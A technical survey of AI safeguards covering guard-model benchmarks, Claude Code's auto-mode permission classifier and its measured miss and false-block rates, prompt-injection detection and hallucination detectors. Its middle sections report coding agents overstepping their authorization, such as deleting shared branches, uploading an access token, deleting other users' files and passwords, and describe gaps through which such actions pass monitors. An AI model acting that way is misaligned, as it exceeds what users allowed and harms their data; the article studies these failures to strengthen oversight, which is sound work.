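Developers who train guard models to reason before giving a verdict assume that the reasoning improves the verdict. Comparisons between finished guards can't test this, because the guards also differ in size and training data. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, therefore trained two versions of the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples. One learned to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and the other only the verdict. Across 13 public test sets, the reasoning version had an F1 of 0.8135 and the verdict-only version 0.8142.

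Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the same examples without the reasoning, and it reached an F1 of 0.829. GuardReasoner, an existing guard trained on the same collection, reasons before it gives a verdict. It scored 0.821 with about 1.2 billion parameters and 0.825 with 3 billion. LeanGuard needed roughly a hundredth of the computing. Its base model is newer than GuardReasoner's, so the result shows that a small encoder is good enough, but not that encoders are better in general. The evidence about the effect of reasoning comes from the pair of Llama models.

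Reasoning seems to have added little because the guard's verdict was usually fixed before the reasoning began. When Na regenerated the guard's reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed for only 5% of texts. A linear probe on the guard's activations was also about as confident near the start of the reasoning as at the end.

The difference was much larger at a strict threshold. With both guards set to flag 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard 10.1%. The reasoning guard gives nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, so its scores do little to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. If 1% of traffic were harmful, about 31% of the texts LeanGuard flagged would be harmful, compared with 9% for the reasoning guard. LeanGuard would still miss more than half of the harmful texts at this threshold, despite its F1 of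 0.83.

Na suggests that either the usual tests are too easy to reward reasoning or nobody has shown that moderation needs it. Several details suggest that the tests are too easy. LeanGuard matched the smaller GuardReasoner using only the first 512 tokens of each text, so few test cases depend on something late in a long conversation. The tests also require a single judgment about harm, while a policy with exceptions and conditions might need several steps.

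Errors in the test labels may also hide differences between good guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open-weight guard for prompts, trained on examples generated from a written constitution using Anthropic's method. For each harmful subcategory, the company generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary. The guard's smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts on seven tests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The company reviewed the apparent misses and concluded that most were labelling errors in the tests. It has an interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is even partly right, the best guards may be close to the highest scores these tests allow.

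### Harmless prompts and ordinary traffic

Two test sets are designed to measure false positives. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. *PGuard* reports results on both, and on two sets that stand in for ordinary use. Alpaca consists mainly of simple instructions written by a language model, and WildChat contains conversations between real people and ChatGPT. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each guard flagged.

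| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| PolyGuard | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, written verdict | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| PGuard, lowest of six variants | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| PGuard, highest of six variants | 17.8% | 17.7% | 0.6% | 9.6% |

Different guards did best on the two difficult sets, WildGuard on XSTest and YuFeng-XGuard on OR-Bench. These sets can help an operator find a particular weakness, such as a reaction to the word "kill", but they can't forecast the number of false flags in real use. YuFeng-XGuard flagged almost nothing on OR-Bench but 10% of WildChat, which comes from real users. Qwen3Guard's rates also depend on the testers' decision to count its "controversial" label as unsafe.

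PGuard's six variants stopped 3.69% to 5.05% of benign text queries, averaged across Alpaca and WildChat, whose rates differ by a factor of more than ten. The WildChat rate, 7% to 10%, is more relevant to someone running a public chatbot. At that rate, a person who sends 20 harmless messages a day would have one or two of them stopped. The rate counts every flag as an error, but some may be correct if the people who prepared the data defined "harmless" differently from the guard's policy.

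The roughly hundredfold gap between this average and Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% does not show how much worse PGuard is, because Anthropic's classifiers looked for only one narrow kind of danger. PGuard's policy has 29 categories, including many subjects that come up in ordinary conversation, and each category adds its own mistakes. If every category wrongly flagged only 0.15% of harmless queries, with no overlap, the total would be 4.35%. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same messages and count only the flags for weapons.

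PGuard, the first stage of a cascade, flagged 0.215% of the answers in Alpaca. A separate guard then reviewed only those answers and cut the share flagged to 0.056%.

### Refusals that distort the results

Tests can misjudge a check when the main model also refuses harmful requests. For example, the check may flag a conversation in which the model refused, as though the harm had happened. Pramod and colleagues measured this with records of AI agents carrying out a harmful task over many steps. They made copies in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. The monitors were general language models instructed to judge the agent's actions, with thresholds that limited false flags on ordinary harmless records to 10%. With most of the models they tried, the monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the altered copies.

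Whether it is a mistake to flag a harmful request that the model refused depends on the flag's purpose. An operator looking for people who repeatedly ask for harmful things may want to see it. But if the flag stops the conversation, the user sees an interruption instead of the refusal, which had already prevented the harm. Some guards distinguish harmful requests from harmful answers. LeanGuard gives separate verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the model refused.

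A test can also count the model's refusals as the guard's. If a chatbot and the guard that screens its prompts together refuse 62 of 100 harmful prompts, a results table may credit all 62 to the guard. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two sources of refusals by counting the fixed message that the guard sends when it blocks a prompt. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, so no refusal is counted twice.

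In one test, WildGuard was placed in front of two open-weight models, and each model was sent 100 harmful prompts of each of two kinds. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of each hundred, and the model itself refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for only 41% to 45% of the prompts that were blocked or refused.

Even that share can overstate the guard's benefit, because the model might have refused some of the blocked prompts on its own. To find out what the guard adds, a tester has to run the same prompts without it, as Anthropic did in its 2025 tests.

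### When the rules change

Guards learn their policy in training, but operators' rules change over time and differ between services. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested how well models adjust to different rules. They labelled 2,000 texts by type of behaviour and target, for example an insult about gender, and wrote rules for four imaginary services. Anything the rules did not forbid was allowed. The shopping site banned all insults in its reviews, while the live chat for esports banned insults about gender but allowed general ones. They gave the rules to more than 20 general language models as instructions, so the results show how hard the task is for capable models but not how well dedicated guards would do.

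GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that models react to offensive wording even when the rules permit it. That is plausible, but some of the drop is probably due to a lower share of violating texts. General insults were the most common violation in the collection, so allowing them leaves fewer violations. If error rates stayed the same, a fall in the share of violating texts from 50% to 29% would lower precision from 0.72 to 0.51. False-positive rates under each set of rules would be better evidence for the conclusion than precision is.

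Na expected reasoning to help more when rules are complicated, but the results here are mixed. Turning on reasoning mode raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 across the four sets of rules from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55.

Wu and colleagues had four guards sort prompts into TRACE's nine risk categories. PolyGuard, the best of all 18 guards at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, had an F1 of only 0.17 on this task. Gpt-oss-safeguard, the one designed to apply a policy supplied at run time, did best with 0.62. An operator who wants to block everything harmful might choose PolyGuard, but one who allows some categories and forbids others needs a guard that identifies the category correctly.

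PGuard lets operators set a separate threshold for each category or ignore some categories. This is a quick way to relax a rule, but it works only if the guard's categories match the new rules. A category for insults in general, for example, could not enforce the esports rule. For this to work, the guard must also report every violation in a text. In another part of the GMP test, most of the harmful texts broke several rules, and the models often found the common violations but missed the rare ones. If a message contains a permitted insult and a forbidden attack on someone's religion, and the guard reports only the insult, the message gets through.

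## Claude Code's automatic approval of tool calls

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. At first, it asked for permission before most such actions. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead, by judging whether the user has authorized the action. A guard model judges whether text is harmful, but a tool call can do damage even when its text contains nothing harmful. For example, whether a command that deletes a folder is acceptable depends on whether the user asked for it.

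Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 design and gives approval fatigue as the reason for it. People who see many permission prompts stop paying attention to them, and users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's prompts. They could also switch off all prompts, but that left them with no protection. Auto mode began as an option, and in August Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

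Anthropic's main concern is overeager actions, which serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user allowed. The company's incident log includes two cases that involved no attack. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In the other, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Auto mode is also meant to stop actions caused by prompt injection and honest mistakes, such as deleting a shared file that the agent assumed was temporary.

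### From tool call to decision

Claude Code first compares each tool call with fixed rules. Tools that can only read or search files always run, and so do commands the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule, such as a rule that allows one particular test command. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Users can also write rules that always block an action or require a person's approval.

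Claude Code makes edits to files inside the project folder without a check. Programmers need these edits constantly, and version control, which stores earlier versions of every file, lets them review and undo the changes. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists sensitive files, including the agent's own settings, as exceptions, and the classifier checks changes to those.

The classifier also handles all remaining calls, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. It is a general Claude model with written instructions, and it checks each call in up to two stages. In the first stage, the model is instructed to block when in doubt and answers with a single token, yes or no. Most calls pass this stage. If a call is flagged, the model gets the same input again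 with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding.

The instructions list what to block, which exceptions to allow and which systems to trust, and users can edit all three lists. The March version had more than twenty blocking rules, covering actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data to outsiders and skipping a review step. The classifier has to judge what a command would do, whatever its wording, and to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

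A separate detector scans tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them. When a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions, the detector adds a warning that the agent should treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. It does not remove the text or stop the task. If the agent follows the planted instructions anyway, the resulting action still has to pass the system's other checks.

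When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, along with an instruction to find a safer way of doing the task. A wrong block therefore usually means one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides. In March, an unattended run ended at that point because no user was there to decide. According to the later documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action.

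### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the text that the agent writes between calls, because an agent about to take a bad action may also write a persuasive argument for it, such as a claim that the user has already agreed. Anthropic also removes tool results, because they are the main route for hostile text and the classifier can usually judge a call without them. For example, if a planted instruction in a file leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block that call without having read the file.

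Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to judge. When shown only the tool calls, it missed the fewest actions but blocked ones that users had plainly requested.

Because the classifier is not shown tool results, it often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that its own software collects. For example, before a command that could discard work not yet saved to version control, Claude Code checks whether any such work exists and passes the result to the classifier.

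A command's text may also not show what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove temporary files in one folder and source code in another. Their remedy, Caper, runs each command in an isolated workspace, records what changed, and gives a language model a short report of the changes. If the model approves, Caper keeps them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

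They tested this on 102 tasks in which one of the project's own tools would destroy a file the user needed. Auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, allowed the damage in 62.7% of the tasks. With the same agent and judging model, but with Caper in place of the built-in check, the damage occurred in 6.9%. On harmless versions of the tasks, Caper blocked 2.0% and auto mode blocked 3.9%. The method covers only effects inside the sealed workspace, because a message cannot be recalled once it has been sent.

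### Anthropic's error rates

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Real calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it also lets through about five of the 52 overeager actions and 39 of the 1,000 leaks that the first stage had flagged.

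The 17% miss rate comes from a small sample, nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier counted that as permission to overwrite the shared history.

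If errors are independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% gives a 55% chance of at least one wrong block in a session of 200 calls. Anthropic does not report what share of calls are dangerous, but if it were one in 1,000, the classifier would correctly block about 8 calls in 10,000 and wrongly block 40. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that the software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions, without separating correct blocks from wrong ones.

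Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) adds two tests by outside companies. Apollo Research wrote synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence for the checks, though, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without them. A checker's effect was easier to see in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where the attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review.

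### The classifier compared with people

The August article also compares the classifier with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

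The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would therefore have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the decline reflects different people at different points in a session rather than the same people over time. Still, it is consistent with approval fatigue.

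The study's setting limits how widely the result applies. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the test did not measure the harder judgment of whether a plausible action went beyond the user's request. Anthropic also does not report how often people and the classifier stopped harmless commands in this study. The figures support replacing routine clicking with the classifier, but they do not show that it outperforms an engineer who carefully reviews a change to an important system. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

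Anthropic's evidence from real use is less direct. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are for safe commands, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

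People can make better approval decisions when the prompt gives them more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless if the prompt describes only the last step.

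The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 24.2% with a fuller display that quoted the user's original limits and stated how the file came about. A plain list of the same events achieved most of this improvement, lowering the rate to 32.5%, and the study was too small to establish that the fuller display was better than the list. The fuller display also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than Anthropic's testers, who faced one bad command in a whole session.

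### Actions outside an unstated limit

The classifier does much worse when the user's request leaves its limits unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, which has 128 tasks in running software systems, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. Each task has a clear goal, but the request doesn't fully specify what the agent may touch or how far it may go. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier never examined edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

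In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba. It counted an action as out of scope if the action affected anything that the benchmark's answer key did not permit. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions (54%), Codex's 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%). The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions, and none blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. The figures can't be used to rank the checkers, because each judged its own agent's actions.

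One task shows how such a miss happens. The user asks the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of ticket numbers. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request does not say so. The agent proposes to delete another person's files, and the checker approves. Looking up the owner would not have shown whether the deletion was allowed, because a user might well want everyone's old files deleted. When Yang and colleagues added the ownership limit to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

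For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the broken rule appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. The team added the missing limits to the requests and had each product judge its recorded actions again. Misses fell from 67%–92% to 8%–26%, and false blocks fell from 10%–42% to 2%–3%. The rates for the original requests differ slightly from those of the first run because the checkers do not always give the same verdict on the same action. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

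The team also ran a common checking procedure with nine models, varying the information each one received. The table shows the average miss rates.

| Information given to the checker | Original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current details of the target, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

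Facts about the target helped only when a limit was stated, because otherwise the checker had nothing to compare them with. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and the owner's name may appear only in an earlier tool result. With limits stated, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they could not see tool results and 4% when they could. This is a drawback of Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results, although the test did not include hostile text in them.

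### Why the miss rates differ so much

Claude Code's checker had a miss rate of 11% in Anthropic's August test, 17% in its March test and 54% in the November study. Changes to the product may explain some of the difference, but the samples differed far more than the product did. The August commands were clearly dangerous. The March actions were real ones that a person had recognized as going too far. The November actions came from a benchmark designed to leave limits unclear, and they were labeled using an answer key that the checker could not see.

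The false-block rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic measured 0.4% on everyday work, most of which is easy to recognize as harmless. Yang and colleagues measured 37% on authorized actions such as deletions, restarts and cancellations, which closely resemble the forbidden ones.

Whether approving an action is an error is debatable when nobody had stated the rule against it. A human reviewer with the same information might have approved it too. But Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat the agent's choices as unauthorized, and gives a vague request to delete branches as an example of what to block. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions, or the agent should at least have asked the user.

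A stronger checker model cannot supply a limit that the user left out. Yang and colleagues replaced each product's checker model with a stronger one from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses seemed to drop from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on 224 authorized actions from a separate set of tasks rose from 23 to 134.

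A failing checker can look strict if the system blocks every request on which the checker gives no usable decision. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on identical actions with and without valid permission in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. When they asked one small model for a structured review, it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of 160 requests, and the system blocked them all. Adding a second reviewer can also block far more legitimate requests than it prevents wrong approvals. In one combination, the second reviewer prevented one wrong approval and rejected 171 legitimate requests.

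Clear limits also change what the agent tries to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks with its approval system off. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't state what it could touch, and in none when the request did. In one test, when asked to tidy a folder, it deleted the only copy of a set of passwords still in use along with the rubbish.

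*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and a third agent on 2,208 requests, most of them vague. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared live system did little to restrain them. By contrast, the three agents in the November study proposed no out-of-scope actions when Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks with limits stated.

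Those limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a user's own rules rarely are. Checkers can also fail to enforce a rule they have. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

The wording of the rules also affects accuracy. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared one-sentence rules with rules that also listed examples and counterexamples. With the longer rules, one model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Of the 23 models compared, 21 gave fewer false alarms with the longer rules. However, Beno works for a company that makes such a check, and AI models wrote and labelled the test cases.

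### An agent that publishes pages

These results apply to an agent that can post, edit or delete web pages, although the tests did not use one. If the agent asks to delete page 4182, the call alone does not show who wrote the page or whether it is live. The publishing software can look up those facts and give them to the checker, so the checker does not have to rely on the agent's account. The publisher also has to write down the agent's limits, for example that it may create drafts and edit its own pages but may not change anyone else's or delete any page.

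Ordinary code can enforce a clear limit. In Claude Code, a user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't publish until I've reviewed it", and the classifier will block actions that violate it. But Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a fixed blocking rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

Claude Code's automatic approval of project edits suits drafts with a version history but not live pages, where readers may see and copy an error before anyone restores the old version. On some websites, saving a file to a particular branch publishes it immediately. Claude Code's default permission therefore excludes branches whose names mark them as publication targets, according to its documentation. A publisher can likewise require approval for any action that changes what readers see, whichever tool performs it.

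A person can give that approval without much fatigue if the agent publishes only a few times a day. Some of Anthropic's customers already make such exceptions. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a health-care company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A Gusto engineer checks each call by hand when working on live systems. Following Hossain and colleagues, the approval prompt should show the exact change, the original instructions and where the material came from. An editor could then notice that a permitted page contains notes the user had marked as private.

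A publishing agent also reads documents that may contain instructions, some from colleagues and some from strangers. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a simulated office where they could send e-mails, post messages and update customer records. Each of the 135 tasks had an authorized and an unauthorized version of the same request. Without information about permissions or sources, the models handled both versions correctly in 5.8% of cases. With a list of permitted actions and verified labels showing who wrote each document, they did so in 49%. A check that blocked every unauthorized call and no others would have raised that only to 63%, because the models failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests. A publisher that counted only blocked actions would not notice those failures.

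If the agent runs overnight, the publisher also has to decide what happens to a blocked page. Claude Code's current rule lets the agent continue with other work, which is reasonable for programming but could leave an urgent correction unpublished until someone looks at it. The system can save the page as a draft, record whether the checker refused permission or failed to return a decision, and alert an editor, who still has to check the facts.

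## Checking answers against supplied documents: the TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth tests

An agent can publish a wrong fact even if it has permission for every action it takes. If the system supplied the documents the model wrote from, a check can compare the finished text with them. Systems usually supply documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection for passages about the user's question and the model bases its answer on the results. This reduces invented statements but does not eliminate them, because the model can misread a passage or add something from memory.

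An answer is faithful if the documents support everything it states. A sentence fails if it contradicts the documents or adds something they don't mention. A good check will therefore flag even a correct fact if the model added it from memory.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the search for the item about the medicine recall returns this notice: "The company is recalling batch 4417 of its 10 mg tablets. Pharmacies received the batch between 3 and 20 March. Patients can return the tablets to any pharmacy." The model writes: "The company has recalled batch 4471 of its 10 mg tablets, which reached pharmacies in March, after two patients fell ill." A check splits this sentence into claims, searches the notice for the relevant passage and tests each claim against it.

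| Claim | Relevant passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The recalled batch is 4471 | "batch 4417" | Contradicted |
| The tablets are 10 mg | "10 mg tablets" | Supported |
| The batch reached pharmacies in March | "between 3 and 20 March" | Supported |
| Two patients fell ill | None | Not mentioned |

The check then combines the verdicts. If *s*(*D*, *c*) is a score for how well passage *D* supports claim *c*, a simple rule is

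answer score = the minimum over all claims *c* of (the maximum over all passages *D* of *s*(*D*, *c*))

The check accepts a claim if any passage supports it, but flags the whole answer if any claim is unsupported. Long answers are therefore more likely to be flagged by mistake. *MiniCheck* (2024) cites a set of biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts each. If a check wrongly flags 2% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag 45% of answers that contain 30 claims, all of them supported.

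Taking the best single passage also fails when the evidence is spread out. If one page of a notice limits the recall to 10 mg tablets and another promises a refund for recalled tablets, neither page alone supports the claim that 10 mg tablets qualify for a refund. To handle this, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, judge every claim twice. A language model first compares the claim with overlapping windows of 25 sentences, where a small contradiction is easier to notice. It then rereads the full text, using the earlier verdict only as a hint about where to look. On one test set, the second reading increased the share of faulty answers caught from 66% to 72%. On a larger set, it caught more faulty answers but also raised more false flags, and F1 stayed the same.

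### How the detectors differ

An entailment model classifies whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. According to *MiniCheck*, such models are less reliable on generated answers because one sentence can contain several facts and the support for each can be scattered through the passage. The developers trained the MiniCheck model on examples with both difficulties. They had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a fact only in combination, and then a document containing them. They also made a version of the document without one of the sentences, so that it no longer supported the fact. The 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets at a four-hundredth of the cost.

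A token-level tagger checks an answer without splitting it into claims. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained an encoder that reads the documents, the question and the answer together. It gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported and joins neighbouring tokens above 50% into a highlighted span. In the recall item, a perfect tagger would highlight "4471" and "after two patients fell ill". The larger version has 396 million parameters, and the system checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor.

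vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, built a cascade called HaluGate around a tagger of this kind. A small classifier first decides, in about 12 milliseconds, whether the prompt calls for facts. A request for a poem skips the remaining checks, which saves time and avoids flags on lines that nobody meant as fact. For factual questions, the tagger marks suspicious spans, and an entailment model removes the flag from any span that the documents do support. This adds a median of 76 milliseconds, compared with two to five seconds for GPT-4 as a judge. The tagger on its own had an F1 of 0.59, missing almost half of the unsupported text, and a third of its flags were false. vLLM gives no accuracy for the complete cascade, which can remove false flags but not recover text that the tagger missed.

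A language model can also judge a whole answer from a written instruction. Kovács and Recski compare such judges with their tagger, LettuceDetect, on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the faulty answers with a precision of 47%, while the larger version of LettuceDetect caught 78% with a precision of 80%. About 35% of the test answers were faulty, so GPT-4 Turbo must have flagged about 59% of the faithful answers and LettuceDetect about 10%. LettuceDetect had an advantage because it was trained on other answers from the same collection.

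Some companies sell these checks as a service. Vectara's check scores the whole answer, and Yu and colleagues counted answers scoring below 0.5, the company's recommended threshold, as unfaithful. An operator could set a higher threshold to catch more errors, but this would also produce more false flags. Amazon's AWS Bedrock Guardrails also checks the message as a whole, according to *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, and Amazon does not disclose how it works. A result for the whole answer is enough to stop it, but an editor still has to find the faulty sentence.

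Ordinary code can check some facts more reliably than a model can. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for invoices that check that each extracted amount appears in the original, preferably next to a label such as "Total", and that the individual items add up. A similar rule would catch the batch number 4471, which appears nowhere in the notice, but it would miss the claim that patients fell ill.

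### Natural errors and errors written to order

Developers need labelled errors to test a detector, and they can get them quickly by asking a model to write some. HaluEval, a widely used test set, includes wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was instructed to write. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) suspected that such errors are unusually easy to spot. The team, mostly at Amazon, built TRIVIA+ from errors models made while trying to answer correctly.

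TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers from three models: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model that the team could not name for legal reasons. The questions and documents come from five existing collections, including web searches and medical papers. The documents average 9,300 characters per question, with a maximum of 94,000. To collect enough errors, the team chose questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Annotators found 35% of the answers unfaithful, but because of this selection the figure does not measure how often the models err in ordinary use.

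For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence of an answer. If they disagreed, the team brought in two more people, and then another two if the disagreement continued. For the rest, three people labelled each sentence. An answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence contradicted the documents or stated something absent from them.

The table shows how six detectors performed on HaluEval, RAGTruth's question-answering task and TRIVIA+. The judges are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different instructions. SelfCheckGPT, which can also work without documents, generates more answers to the same question and tests whether they agree with the original.

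| Detector | HaluEval F1 | RAGTruth precision | RAGTruth detection rate | TRIVIA+ precision | TRIVIA+ detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain instruction | 0.825 | 48% | 86% | 60% | 82% |
| Judge, with three examples | 0.828 | 49% | 88% | 59% | 85% |
| Judge, automatically improved instruction | 0.843 | 37% | 96% | 56% | 83% |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.870 | 21% | 94% | 49% | 84% |
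| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 21% | 92% | 63% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each set | 0.996 | 64% | 70% | 58% | 77% |

Every detector had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval, but none reached 0.7 on RAGTruth or TRIVIA+, where the errors are natural. Both versions of SelfCheckGPT dropped to about 0.34 on RAGTruth. The fine-tuned model fell from 0.996 to 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+. It had probably learned to recognize the style of answers that GPT-3.5 writes when told to be wrong, which doesn't help it detect errors that models make without being told to. Even the lower scores for this model and SelfCheckGPT are slightly too high, because Chen and colleagues chose the detectors' thresholds using the test answers.

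The same doubt applies to newer detectors that developers train and test on inserted errors. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) extended LettuceDetect to program code by having a language model make small changes to answers that were correct. The new detector had an F1 of 0.60 for locating the changes in code, compared with 0.17 for the older LettuceDetect and 0.22 for the best general-purpose judge. The older tools clearly don't transfer to code, but the new detector's lead may be smaller on mistakes that programming agents make themselves.

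The plain judge's results on TRIVIA+ imply that it flagged about 29% of faithful answers. If 5% of a service's answers were unfaithful and the judge made errors at the same rates, its precision would be 13%. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so a current model may well do better.

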